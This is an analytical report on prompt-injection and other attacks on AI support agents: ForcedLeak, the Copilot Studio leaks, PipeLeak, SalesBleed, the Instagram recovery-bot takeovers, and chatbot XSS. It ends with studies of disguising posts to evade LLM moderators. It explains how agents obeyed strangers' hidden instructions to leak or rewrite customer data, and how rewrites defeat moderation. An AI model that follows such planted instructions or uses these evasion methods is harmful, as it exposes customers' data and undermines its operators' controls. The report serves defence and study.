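Suppose a stranger fills in the enquiry form on a furniture shop's website on Saturday. Ordinary software saves the entry in the customer database, where it has no effect. On Monday, a salesperson asks an AI assistant to summarize the weekend's enquiries. The assistant's software adds the entry to the salesperson's request, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. If the model follows an instruction in the entry, its tool calls run with the salesperson's access rights, even though the stranger never logged in and has no rights.

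The delay makes the attack harder in some ways. The attacker usually can't watch the agent's replies and adjust, and has to guess what an employee will ask and which tools the agent has. But employees tend to ask predictable questions about new enquiries, a public form may accept unlimited entries, and the company's logs will show an authorized employee making a routine request.

### Three conditions for a data leak

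An agent can leak data in this way only if it reads untrusted text (text a stranger could have written), can reach private data, and can send information to a place where the stranger can collect it. The software developer Simon Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of these stops the leak, even if the model follows the hidden instruction exactly. For example, the entry in the furniture shop's form might ask for other customers' phone numbers. If the assistant reads only what staff have written, it never sees the request. If it can open only the enquiry it is summarizing, the only phone number it can reveal is the one the stranger typed in. If it can only display plain text to the salesperson, the numbers reach only the salesperson, who was already allowed to see them.

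None of these changes depends on the model recognizing an attack, which no developer can guarantee. But a company has to remove the condition completely, and that is often impractical in customer service, where an agent has to read what strangers write and needs the customer's record to answer most questions. The remaining condition is the agent's ability to send data out, which is easy to underestimate. An agent can send data by email, but also in a link that somebody clicks or in the address of an image that a browser loads automatically. Two agents can also meet the conditions together, for example if one reads the enquiries and passes a summary to another that can send email.

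### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store their customers' contact details, sales and correspondence. Its Agentforce platform lets these companies build AI agents that work with those records. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website for potential customers, or leads, and saves their responses in the same database.

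Noma Security, an Israeli startup, found that an entry in this form could make Agentforce send out other leads' details. It reported the flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, the entry in Noma's demonstration took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce an ordinary question about that lead. The agent then did what the employee wanted and also followed the instructions in the entry. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that Noma collected email addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* adds that an attacker might also have taken sales plans and internal communications.

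The attack used an image to get the data out. When a browser displays an image from another website, it sends that site the image's address, and an address can contain data. To prevent this, Salesforce had a list of the web domains its pages could contact. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could register it for about five dollars, according to The Hacker News (2025). Its new owner would have received whatever the agent put in the address, and the traffic would have looked legitimate. Noma said that without a way around the list, getting the data out "would have been impossible". Without it, the agent would still have read the entry and followed it, so this fairly directly supports the claim that removing one condition is enough.

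Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and took back the domain. From 8 September it also enforced a rule called Trusted URLs for AI agents. Under this rule, the software blocks any outside web address that an agent generates or calls unless an administrator has approved it, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Noma disclosed the flaw on 25 September.

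The fix limits the web addresses to which the agent can send data. The agent still reads what strangers type into the form, and it can still access other leads. Administrators have to keep the list of approved addresses up to date, and the original flaw came from an outdated entry on such a list. They can approve many addresses at once with a wildcard, and each approval applies throughout the company's Salesforce system, so an administrator who approves a site for an unrelated purpose may also let the agent send data there. The list doesn't cover email, so an agent that can send it needs a separate restriction. The list also doesn't remove malicious entries already in the database, and Noma advised companies to audit their existing leads for unusual instructions.

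ForcedLeak has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to The Hacker News. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how many people have tried it.

Noma sells security for AI agents and had raised 100 million dollars earlier that year, so it had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound alarming. But Salesforce's response mostly supports Noma's account. A spokesperson said the company was "aware of the vulnerability" and had released patches that stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. The spokesperson did not dispute any of Noma's claims or say whether anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The spokesperson also accurately called the security of prompt injection "a complex and evolving area", and did not promise that the problem was solved.

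### The Copilot Studio demonstration

ForcedLeak needed an employee to ask a question. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Zenity, which also sells security for AI agents, showed that a customer service agent can leak data with no employee involved.

In October 2024 Microsoft published a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code. The agent watched an inbox for customers' requests, looked up each customer's history, worked out which consultant should handle the request, and emailed that consultant. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a pair of articles from 2025, describes a simplified replica. Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own agent. The replica had the same kind of open inbox, a file listing the representative for each account, and tools for reading Salesforce records and sending email.

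The researchers emailed the replica as an outsider would. It replied with the names of its information sources and a list of its tools, including an internal one that belonged to the platform. In the second article, Zenity Labs reports that the agent then emailed them the whole file of account representatives, followed by dozens of customer records, as many as fitted in one message. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that the file had only about ten rows and that the customer records came from a Salesforce test environment, although Zenity describes what the agent sent as the company's entire CRM. The experiment shows that the agent would hand over the information it could access, but it provides less evidence of how much a thief could have taken from a large company before somebody noticed.

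No person approved the agent's tool calls, and no effective filter checked them. Zenity says the attack got past all of Microsoft's security measures but does not list them. None of them stopped the agent from emailing customer records to an unknown address outside the company. The agent's job was to forward requests to colleagues, so it presumably had no need to email outsiders. If ordinary software had limited its email tool to the company's own addresses, the agent could not have followed the hidden instruction to send the records out, but it could still have forwarded requests.

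Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the problem critical and paid a bounty of 8,000 dollars. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that looks for hostile instructions and blocks them before they reach the agent.

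Unlike Salesforce's repair, this one relies on a classifier, which is meant to remove hostile instructions from the text an agent reads but does not change the agent's access to data and email. Zenity argues that a classifier cannot be enough, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. Zenity sells an alternative, but its argument is sound. A list of permitted addresses blocks the same destinations however an attacker words the instruction, although the list may be wrong, as Salesforce's was.

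Zenity is less consistent about who was at fault. *AgentFlayer* argues that agents are unsafe "even if you build them just right". But on a page advertising its protection for Copilot Studio, Zenity calls the demonstration agent "misconfigured" and says it gave untrusted users privileged permissions. Both descriptions have some merit. Microsoft's critical rating suggests that it saw a flaw in its platform, but whoever sets up an agent also decides who can write to it and what it can open. Zenity advises naming the exact senders who may trigger an agent. That would work for an internal tool, but not for an inbox that must accept messages from new customers.

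Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), written by an independent specialist who is generally suspicious of security researchers' reports, calls this one "sobering reading". *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter issue that accompanied the researchers' conference talk in August 2025, reports that they found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet. Mitchell's article describes that many agents as "wide open" to similar attacks, but finding an agent does not establish that it follows hidden instructions or has any private data to expose.

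### Hidden instructions that change records

The three conditions describe leaks. An attacker who wants to change something may not need the agent to send anything out.

*Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant. The attack began with a public support form, and the researchers found hundreds of these forms through ordinary web searches. When a sales representative later asked Einstein about open cases, an instruction in one of them made it replace the email addresses in the company's contact records with addresses the attacker chose. Employees would then have sent private data through the attacker's mail server in emails they thought were going to customers. Because the agent itself sent nothing to the attacker, a rule about web addresses would not have helped.

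The flaw affected only companies that had enabled a particular optional action. Salesforce told the researchers that its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on it. It closed the report without giving a date for a fix.

On 14 August 2025, soon after the talk, Salesforce announced that Agentforce would require a person's confirmation before updating contact details. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection as the reason but do not mention Zenity, so the timing may be a coincidence. On 25 August the company extended the requirement to its other standard actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. It left customers to set the same requirement for actions they had built.

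Confirmation should work reasonably well when an employee has asked for a summary and sees a request to change 400 email addresses. It will probably work less well when the hidden change resembles the one the employee asked for, or when employees confirm dozens of actions a day. It is not possible when an agent runs with nobody watching, as McKinsey's did.

### Comparable disclosures in 2026

Researchers found more flaws of this kind in both companies' products in 2026. In April, Capsule Security described one in Copilot Studio and another, which it called PipeLeak, in Agentforce. In September, Zenity published another Agentforce flaw, which it called SalesBleed. The table lists them with the 2025 cases.

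| Case | Where the text entered | What the agent exposed or changed | How data could leave | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio replica, 2025 | Email to a support inbox | Account list and test customer records | Email | Fixed, apparently with a classifier |
| Salesforce Einstein, 2025 | Public support form | Customers' email addresses | Staff's later messages to customers | Said a fix was under way |
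| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Public sales form | Leads' email addresses | Image address on an expired domain | Recovered the domain and restricted web addresses |
| Copilot Studio form flaw, 2026 | SharePoint form | Customer data | Email | Fixed by Microsoft, no action needed from customers |
| PipeLeak, 2026 | Public sales form | Lead data | Email | Patched, but called "configuration-specific" |
| SalesBleed, 2026 | Public sales form | Company names and deal sizes | Domain name lookups | Fixed the filter on web addresses |

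Three disclosures within twelve months involve the same public sales form. Each time, the agent treated a stranger's entry as instructions, but the method of getting data out differed. PipeLeak sent the data by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), and the Trusted URLs rule was never meant to cover email.

SalesBleed bypassed the rule itself. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to look up the site's name, and the lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so any data in the name can leave before a page or image loads. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity used such lookups to get past the part of the rule that removes unapproved addresses from an agent's answers. The company's staff did not have to click on anything.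 Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August, five weeks before Zenity published.

Removing a condition that a leak depends on stops the leak. SalesBleed was still possible because Salesforce had restricted the ways an agent could send data out without removing them all. Blocking the known ways of sending data is weaker protection than giving the agent no means of sending any, though the two can look the same from the outside until someone finds another route. Zenity also says its instruction could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. Reducing that access would have limited the loss however the data left.

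The vendor and the discoverer disagreed most over PipeLeak. According to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, Capsule claimed that Agentforce treated a lead's text as part of its task, while Salesforce replied that the issue was "configuration-specific". That reply shifts some responsibility to the companies that set up the agents, and it may be accurate, since an agent without an email tool could not have leaked data by email. The article also reports that data leaked from Copilot Studio even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious, so the flag could help investigators afterwards but did not protect the data.

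The Copilot Studio flaw scored 7.5, less than ForcedLeak, although both allowed a stranger to take customer data through a form. The CVSS formula explains how such gaps can arise. For an attack that anyone can launch over the internet, easily, with no login and no action by the victim, version 3.1 gives:

score = 3.89 + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], rounded up to one decimal place

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for damage to confidentiality, record integrity and system availability. Each is 0 for no damage and 0.56 for high damage. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists high damage to confidentiality and none to the other two, which gives 3.89 + 6.42 × 0.56, or 7.5. If the attacker could also have rewritten records at will, the score would have been 9.1. The same leak can therefore be scored 7.5 or 9.1, depending on what the scorer thinks the agent's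 tools could do.

### Evidence of criminal use

All six cases are demonstrations by researchers. The accounts of ForcedLeak, the Copilot Studio replica and SalesBleed name no company that lost data to criminals in this way. Some headlines suggest that data was stolen. SecurityWeek's refers to a "hack" that "enabled" data theft, but the article explains what an attacker could have done. The text of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) likewise describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered and mentions no theft.

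According to STAR Labs, Microsoft classifies the 2026 Copilot Studio flaw as "not exploited". The same listing includes an automated forecast that put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 1.4%. It would be a mistake to rely on that number, because Microsoft had already repaired the service centrally and the forecast covers only this flaw, not hidden instructions in general.

In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This is evidence of intent and some investment, but it does not confirm a theft from a support system.

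One reason for the gap may be that thieves had easier methods. Mitchell describes two real thefts of CRM data from the summer of 2025, neither of which involved an AI agent. In one, attackers posing as human resources or IT staff contacted employees of the software company Workday. In the other, attackers persuaded administrators to install a fake version of a Salesforce data tool, and Google was among the victims. A criminal who can get a whole database by telephone has little reason to experiment with web forms. That could change as companies train staff to resist such calls and give AI agents wider access.

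The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that leaves obvious damage. In a case like ForcedLeak, the company would have seen a form entry among thousands, an employee's normal question, and a request to a domain on its own approved list, so it might never connect the lost data to the form. The stored entries would remain, though, and the audit that Noma recommended would find failed attempts as well as successful ones. If Salesforce or a few of its large customers published the results of such audits, outsiders could estimate how often people try this attack, which they can't learn from further demonstrations.

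## Missing identity checks and ordinary software flaws around support agents

Criminals took over thousands of Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026 by asking Meta's AI support assistant for help getting into them. They needed no hidden instructions, because the software behind the assistant sent reset links to addresses without checking that they matched the accounts.

### How strangers received the reset links

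In a password reset, the company sends a link to the email address the account owner gave it earlier, so only someone who can read that inbox can choose a new password. This works only if the company takes the address from its own records. If the person requesting the reset supplies the address, they can receive the link without owning the account.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failed identity check in High Touch Support, a tool that helped people who were locked out of Instagram. When someone asked for a reset link, the system should have rejected the request if the address they gave differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it did not compare the two properly.

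Press accounts differ slightly from the letter. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant linked a new email address to the account and sent a one-time code there, which allowed a password reset. In that version, the system verified only that the requester controlled the new address, not that they owned the account.

Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reports that Meta's support system treated a user's physical location as a sign of authorization. Location is poor evidence of identity because everyone in the account owner's city shares it and software can fake it.

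The attackers got into the accounts of the Obama White House, unused since 2017, the retailer Sephora, and the US Space Force's senior enlisted leader. They posted pro-Iranian messages on some accounts, but many of the attackers were probably after money. Krebs on Security reports that they claimed the short account names they had seized could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

### 20,225 people or 34,000 accounts

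The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. In the Nebraska letter, Meta says it counted users in that state whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had "likely accessed". Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

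Meta calls the Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound because some of those people may have been recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same explanation to the national total, which is reasonable if Meta counted everyone the same way.

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents, seen by *The New York Times*, that list roughly 34,000 affected accounts, of which 20,000 were breached. The 20,000 figure matches the Maine filing, so the two sources do not really conflict.

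Meta has not publicly explained the other 14,000 or so accounts. An attacker may have reset the passwords on these accounts but been unable to log in because the owners had two-factor authentication. That would fit the letter's count, which includes only people without two-factor authentication.

The internal documents also suggest that attackers entered more than 3,500 accounts. Attackers changed the usernames on that many, which an owner recovering a password would be unlikely to do. If Meta found all the misuse, the total is between 3,500 and 20,225.

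### When the attacks began

Press reports date the start to March, April or May. Isaac and Tan write that hackers discovered the bug in May, but a photo caption with the same article gives March. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, a digest of the story, also gives March. Quartz, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users were discussing the flaw as early as March, the month Meta launched the assistant widely.

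These dates may describe different events. People could have discussed the flaw in March before anyone used it much, and 17 April may be the earliest misuse that Meta could trace. Krebs on Security reports that word spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May, the same day Meta says it discovered the problem. If Meta's filing is right, someone had found the flaw before May, though May does fit as the time when the method became widely known.

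Meta does not explain in the filing how it arrived at 17 April, so earlier misuse remains possible. By Meta's dates, the flaw could be abused for more than six weeks. Meta noticed it on the day instructions spread publicly, which suggests that its routine monitoring had missed thousands of suspicious resets, though Meta does not say in the filing what alerted it.

### Whether two-factor authentication helped

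The attack probably worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication. Meta wrote that an attacker could log in only if the owner had not enabled it, and Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released a video of the method said it had failed on every account with a second factor. Their agreement is fairly good evidence because Meta and the hackers had opposite reasons to exaggerate. Earlier, SecurityWeek had written that the attack "inexplicably" bypassed two-factor authentication, and Quartz had said the same.

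There is at least one reported exception. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays a claim by Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, that someone hacked a secondary account of Wong's despite two-factor authentication. Nobody seems to have established how. The attacker may have used another route, or two-factor authentication may have failed in some cases. Some other owners may have reported takeovers when attackers had changed their passwords but could not log in.

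### What Meta repaired

Meta says that on the day it discovered the misuse, it disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link the faulty code had produced. It required a security check on all potentially affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It also promised to fix the email comparison before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. According to the Maine listing, Meta notified the people affected on 19 June.

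The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that accounts were still being hijacked a day after Meta announced a fix. Telegram users claimed that Meta had removed only the button leading to the assistant and left the system behind it reachable, but Android Authority could not confirm this. If Meta's letter is accurate, the later reports involved either another method or accounts that attackers had entered before the fix, but outsiders can't tell which.

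According to Isaac and Tan, the internal documents record a decision to pause one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave all products on. This is consistent with the statement that the faulty tool was "disabled" if the experiment was that tool, but Meta did not withdraw AI from customer support generally.

Meta had a reason to keep using automated agents for account recovery. It told the *Times* that they had increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. Locked-out owners who cannot reach a person have a real problem, and 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that victims of these takeovers could not reach one either. But the 30% figure covers only 2025, so it does not include the accounts that strangers took over through the recovery process in 2026.

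### The dispute over the cause

Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". A spokesperson told Gizmodo that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

Meta's promised repair supports its narrow claim that the fault lay outside the model. Meta said it would fix the address comparison, which is ordinary software, and mentioned no change to the model. Had that comparison worked, nobody could have obtained a link at an unmatched address, however they worded the request.

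"Functioned as intended" is still a weak defence of the product. Meta intended the tool to take requests from people who could not log in and pass them to software that could hand over an account. It also removed the faulty code by switching off the tool, so the code was not separate from the tool in any way that would matter to a user.

404 Media blamed the decision to give technical support to a chatbot, which it called an "extreme risk". That criticism depends on whether an attacker could have reached the same faulty code without the assistant, for example through Instagram's normal reset page. Unless the assistant was just one of several ways in, Meta created the opening when it built the assistant, even if the model made no mistake. It seems likelier that Meta created the opening this way, because the first misuse in the filing came only a month after Meta announced the assistant, but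 Meta has not published enough to confirm it.

Experts told Reuters (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*) that the attack was a prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified, and the filing, made four days after he wrote, supports him. The attackers asked for a service the tool existed to provide. It would have been an injection if Meta had told the model to refuse unmatched addresses and the attackers had got it to accept them anyway, but Meta's letter mentions no such instruction.

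How a company classifies the flaw affects which repair it chooses. A company that sees prompt injection may buy a filter for hostile wording, but a polite request for a reset link contains no hostile wording. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift came closer to the filing when he told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls", although Meta's letter describes a control that existed but failed. A routine test that requested a link for an unmatched address and expected a refusal should have caught the failure.

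### Model output that a browser runs as code

Other flaws around support agents affect the web page that displays the conversation. If the page displays someone's text unchanged, a browser may run any code in it as part of the page. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, is much older than language models. Programmers usually prevent it by escaping the text, which means replacing the characters that mark code with harmless equivalents before display.

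In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported a cross-site scripting flaw in Lena, a support chatbot on Lenovo's website that used OpenAI's GPT-4. They got Lena to produce a reply that contained code, and the chat page ran it. Lenovo's system also stored the conversation, so if the customer then asked for a human, the support worker's browser would load the reply and run the code too.

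The researchers showed that such code could send out session cookies, the short strings a website uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. They warned that an attacker with a support worker's cookie might have entered Lenovo's support system as that worker, without a password. Cybernews did not report that anyone had stolen customers' data in this way, and Lenovo fixed the flaw before the researchers published.

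Escaping would have stopped the attack even if Lena had followed all of the researchers' instructions. A website can also mark its session cookies so that code on the page cannot read them, which limits the damage if a programmer forgets to escape something.

### Conversation records that the server did not verify

A support system must also track which conversation belongs to whom. It usually gives each conversation an identifier, a long string that the customer's browser sends back with every message. A common type has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing somebody else's. But identifiers can leak through logs or shared screenshots, so the server needs to check that the person presenting one is entitled to use it.

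In December 2025 the British security company Pen Test Partners published details of four flaws in the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. One was that the server did not verify conversation and message identifiers, and accepted values the testers had made up. Another was cross-site scripting, as at Lenovo, though the testers ran code only in their own browser. They warned that an attacker might combine the two flaws to plant code in a conversation that another customer would open, but they did not test this by trying to reach other customers' conversations.

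The remaining two flaws involved the chatbot's guardrail, a filter meant to keep conversations on permitted subjects. The customer's browser sent the whole conversation to the server with each new message. Eurostar's system attached a cryptographic signature to messages that had passed the filter, which should have revealed any later change. However, the server verified only the newest message, so the model could receive earlier ones that the filter had never approved. The testers used this weakness to make the chatbot reveal its instructions and the name of the underlying model.

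Those disclosures did little harm by themselves. The design error is more interesting, because the filter may have correctly classified every message it received and still provided no protection. A server can avoid this error by keeping its own copy of the conversation or by checking a signature that covers all of it.

Eurostar also handled the report poorly. Pen Test Partners first wrote in June 2025 and got no answer. Eurostar had moved its system for receiving such reports and lost track of this one. When the testers followed up on LinkedIn, a Eurostar security manager suggested some people might consider this blackmail. The company eventually found the report and fixed at least some of the flaws before publication. Pen Test Partners did not report any abuse by criminals.

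### Bots that share a cloud project

The damage a faulty bot can do also depends on what else runs in the same environment. In July 2026 the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw that could let one compromised bot affect others in the same Google Cloud project. A project groups a Google customer's programs, data and permissions.

Companies may put several bots in one project so that they share a bill and a team of administrators. They may then assess each bot's risk separately and overlook the risk that one bot poses to another. For example, a company may test a bot that only recites opening hours lightly because it looks harmless. But if someone who compromises that bot can also affect the bot that issues refunds, the refund bot is no safer than the lightly tested one.

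Running more bots also raises the chance that at least one is compromised. If a company runs ten, and each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, that chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With strict separation, the refund bot's risk stays at 2%. If an attacker can use any bot to compromise all the others, the refund bot's risk rises to about 18%. Bots built by one team probably share mistakes, so their risks wouldn't be independent, but separation still limits what an attacker gains from each mistake.

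An attacker can exploit this kind of flaw only after compromising a bot, so it makes another attack worse but does not provide the way in. It is less of a concern for a company with one well-tested bot than for one whose departments all build their own.

### Email addresses as proof of identity

In August 2026 Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, disclosed a case of misplaced trust in email identity. This mistake is natural because customer service has long used email addresses to find customers' records, and people easily confuse finding a record with proving a right to it.

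The sender's software supplies the address at the top of an email, but receiving systems can check it using three standards. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a signature that the domain's owner controls, and DMARC checks that at least one of these results matches the domain the reader sees. Passing DMARC shows that the domain authorized the message, but not which person at a shared address wrote it or whether that person may change a particular customer's account.

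A support system that acts on an email has to establish that the message came from the address it shows, that the address belongs to the account, and that the account's owner is allowed to have the action performed. Instagram's recovery system failed to establish that the address belonged to the account. A language model can't establish any of these facts by reading the message, because an impostor can write exactly what the owner would write.

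### What the model added

Programmers knew about all of these weaknesses before companies had language models. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) calls the Instagram assistant a "confused deputy", a program that has more authority than the person using it and misuses that authority on the person's behalf. In the computer scientist Norm Hardy's original 1988 example, a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

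This old mistake is easier to make with a language model, which obscures where information came from. A traditional reset form has a field for the email address, and a programmer can see that anything in it came from a stranger. In a conversation, the address arrives among other sentences and later appears in a tool call, where it looks the same as an address from the company's records. Something similar happened at Lenovo. A programmer who would always escape a customer's text before displaying it might trust a reply from the company's own chatbot, even though a customer had effectively written part of it.

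The model also lets more people attempt the attack. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion as human support staff. Instagram's staff might have made the same mistake if their software had made it possible. But an attacker would have had to wait for a staff member to answer, and someone on the staff might have wondered why so many people had lost access to both their password and their email. Meta's upper figure works out to about 450 accounts a day.

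Malwarebytes also says that the assistant had permission to change accounts "without being taught" how to verify the owner. That decision belongs in an authorization check rather than in what the assistant is taught. Such a check is harder to build for account recovery than for a refund, because the customer has no login to compare the request with. The software has to rely on something the company recorded before the conversation began, and an owner who has lost access to the old email address may have no such proof left.

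## Posts written to mislead an LLM moderator

Someone writing a prohibited post needs the moderator to pass it and the intended readers to understand it. These aims conflict, since a disguise that hides the meaning from a model may also hide it from people. But the writer can exploit differences in how people and language models read.

A person sees a post's layout, emphasis and letter shapes on a screen, but an LLM moderator usually receives only a single sequence of tokens. The software that prepares the tokens may discard the formatting, and even when it keeps some, the model does not receive the image a reader sees. A message that is obvious to a reader can therefore be hard to detect or broken up in the model's input.

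When a platform removes a post, its author learns that this version failed and can try another. The model stays the same until the company changes it.

### Harmful text that people can see

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, measured the gap between human and machine reading. They studied disguises that change how text looks and how it is arranged, and used only formatting that ordinary users can apply on sites such as X, Reddit and YouTube. Most of their test posts hid a harmful sentence of up to ten words in a harmless review.

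The researchers first tested which formats people could still read. In the first round, 120 participants compared 108 kinds of formatting in pairs and chose the one that made the harmful text easier to recognize. In the second, another 250 people read posts in the best 21 formats and typed out any harmful words they saw. Some participants who reported full recognition had typed only a word or two. After corrections, average recognition fell from 83% to 80%. The researchers kept the ten formats in which at least 80% of readers recognized the harmful text.

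They then submitted disguised posts to commercial moderation services and open models. The paper gives the number of systems as thirteen in some places and ten in others, and its main single-attempt results cover ten. Without a disguise, GPT-4o caught 89–100% of the harmful sentences, depending on the category. With the most recognizable format, which 92% of readers saw through, it caught 2–4%. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 75–98% to zero. Microsoft's Azure service caught the most disguised sentences, at 12–17%.

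With three attempts, detection fell below 1% on every system, in formats that at least 86% of readers recognized. A post counted as detected only if the system flagged all three versions. A system with an independent 14% chance of flagging each version would flag all three about 0.3% of the time (0.14³). It would still flag about one version in seven, so a platform that restricted accounts after a single refusal would see results closer to those for a single attempt.

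The participants behind the recognition figures had read a warning about harmful language, and the survey asked them to find it. In two control surveys with only harmless text, they reported harm in about 3% of judgments, so they were not answering yes to everything. But somebody scrolling through reviews would probably notice less. Yang and colleagues accept this and describe their recognition rates as a worst case. This difference matters less for an advertisement for illegal goods, whose buyers may be looking for it, than for an insult meant to hurt someone who comes across it by chance.

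Visual cues explain only part of the effect. On Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier, about 70% of the concealed sentences escaped detection without any visual cue, probably because the harmless text around them lowered the score. Adding visual cues raised the figure to 99%. The tests also used vendors' services instead of live platforms, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are no longer current. Newer models that receive only text have the same blind spot in principle, but we don't know how much they miss.

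Changing the score threshold did little to stop the attack unless it also made the systems much less accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers have to build knowledge of these visual changes into the model, because instructions and examples in a prompt did not generalize well. They did not notify the vendors before submitting the paper, arguing that no single vendor could fix the vulnerability, but promised to notify all six afterwards. Platforms could also offer users fewer formatting options, or give the model an image of each post as readers will see it, which would cost more per post.

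### Posts rewritten after a refusal

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people keep revising their posts. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese internet company Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts covered advertising that diverts users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Experienced moderators wrote down what each post really meant.

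An LLM then rewrote the posts over twelve rounds, using the moderator's response to earlier versions. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and a second check found that the harmful meaning was still recognizable:

evasion rate = rewrites that pass and keep their harmful meaning ÷ all rewrites

Without the second condition, an attacker could score perfectly by turning every post into a weather report.

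The table compares the share of original posts that seven leading models missed with the evasion rate after twelve rounds.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Evasion rate after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
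| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The figures in the first column are high partly because real people had already disguised these posts well enough to get past a platform's moderation. These figures do not measure how often the models miss ordinary violations.

The average evasion rate was about 90% for pornography and for gambling and fraud, but 62.5% for abuse. GPT-5.5 missed 98% of the rewritten gambling posts and 47% of the abusive ones. An insult may be harder to disguise because it has to remain insulting, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

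Smaller open models did worse, with an average evasion rate of 91.2%. This group included three models and a version of each that the researchers had trained on 5,000 posts from a production moderation platform, half of them harmful. Training lowered the evasion rate for one model from 92.2% to 89.1%, left another almost unchanged, and raised the third from 90.6% to 92.5%. So training on a platform's own posts gave no reliable protection at this scale, though a large platform has far more than 5,000 labelled examples and could also train on rewritten posts.

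Jian and colleagues had people check 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. People found harmful meaning in 84% of those that the automatic check had counted as readable, and in 77% of those that it had not. Because the check missed so many harmful rewrites, the researchers call their evasion rate a conservative lower bound. This does not quite follow, because the check also counted some rewrites that people did not find harmful. If 16% of the counted successes were not harmful, the 80.3% rate for leading models falls to 67%, and it returns to 80.3% only if many of the uncounted rewrites also got past the moderator. Applying both percentages puts the true rate between about 67% and 83%. The rate is high either way, but 80.3% is more likely to be slightly too high than too low.

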